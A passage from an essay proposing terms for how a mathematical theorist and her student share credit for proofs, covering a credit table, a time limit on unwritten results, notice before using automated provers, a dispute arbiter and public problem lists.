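| He proves a result that is already in her encrypted file | The student, unless both prefer a joint paper | The date of her file, and that he had not seen it |
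| An AI model finds the proof | Whoever checks and explains it | The model, and the source of the conjecture |
| The approach fails | Whoever writes the account | Whose idea it was, and where it failed |

A time limit would deal with results the theorist has announced but not written up. If she hasn't written up a theorem within, say, a year, the student may do it as sole author and call it her theorem, as Fujiwara did for Gabber. If she wants to be a co-author, she has to write part of the paper. They should also agree that neither will run an automated prover on the problem without telling the other. Otherwise she could settle his thesis topic overnight for a few hundred dollars, perhaps without meaning to compete with him.

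They should name a third person to decide disputes, preferably someone who understands the mathematics and does not depend on the architect for work. This may be the hardest term to meet in a small field. For example, most people who know infra-Bayesianism well enough to judge whether a sketch was nearly a proof learned it from Kosoy or have worked with her.

A private agreement doesn't bind a stranger who finds the conjecture online, so the theorist can put the same information in her public problem list. For each conjecture, she can give its status and say how she will treat anyone who proves it. A sentence such as "I have a proof in my notes and will not claim authorship if you publish yours first" would be enough.
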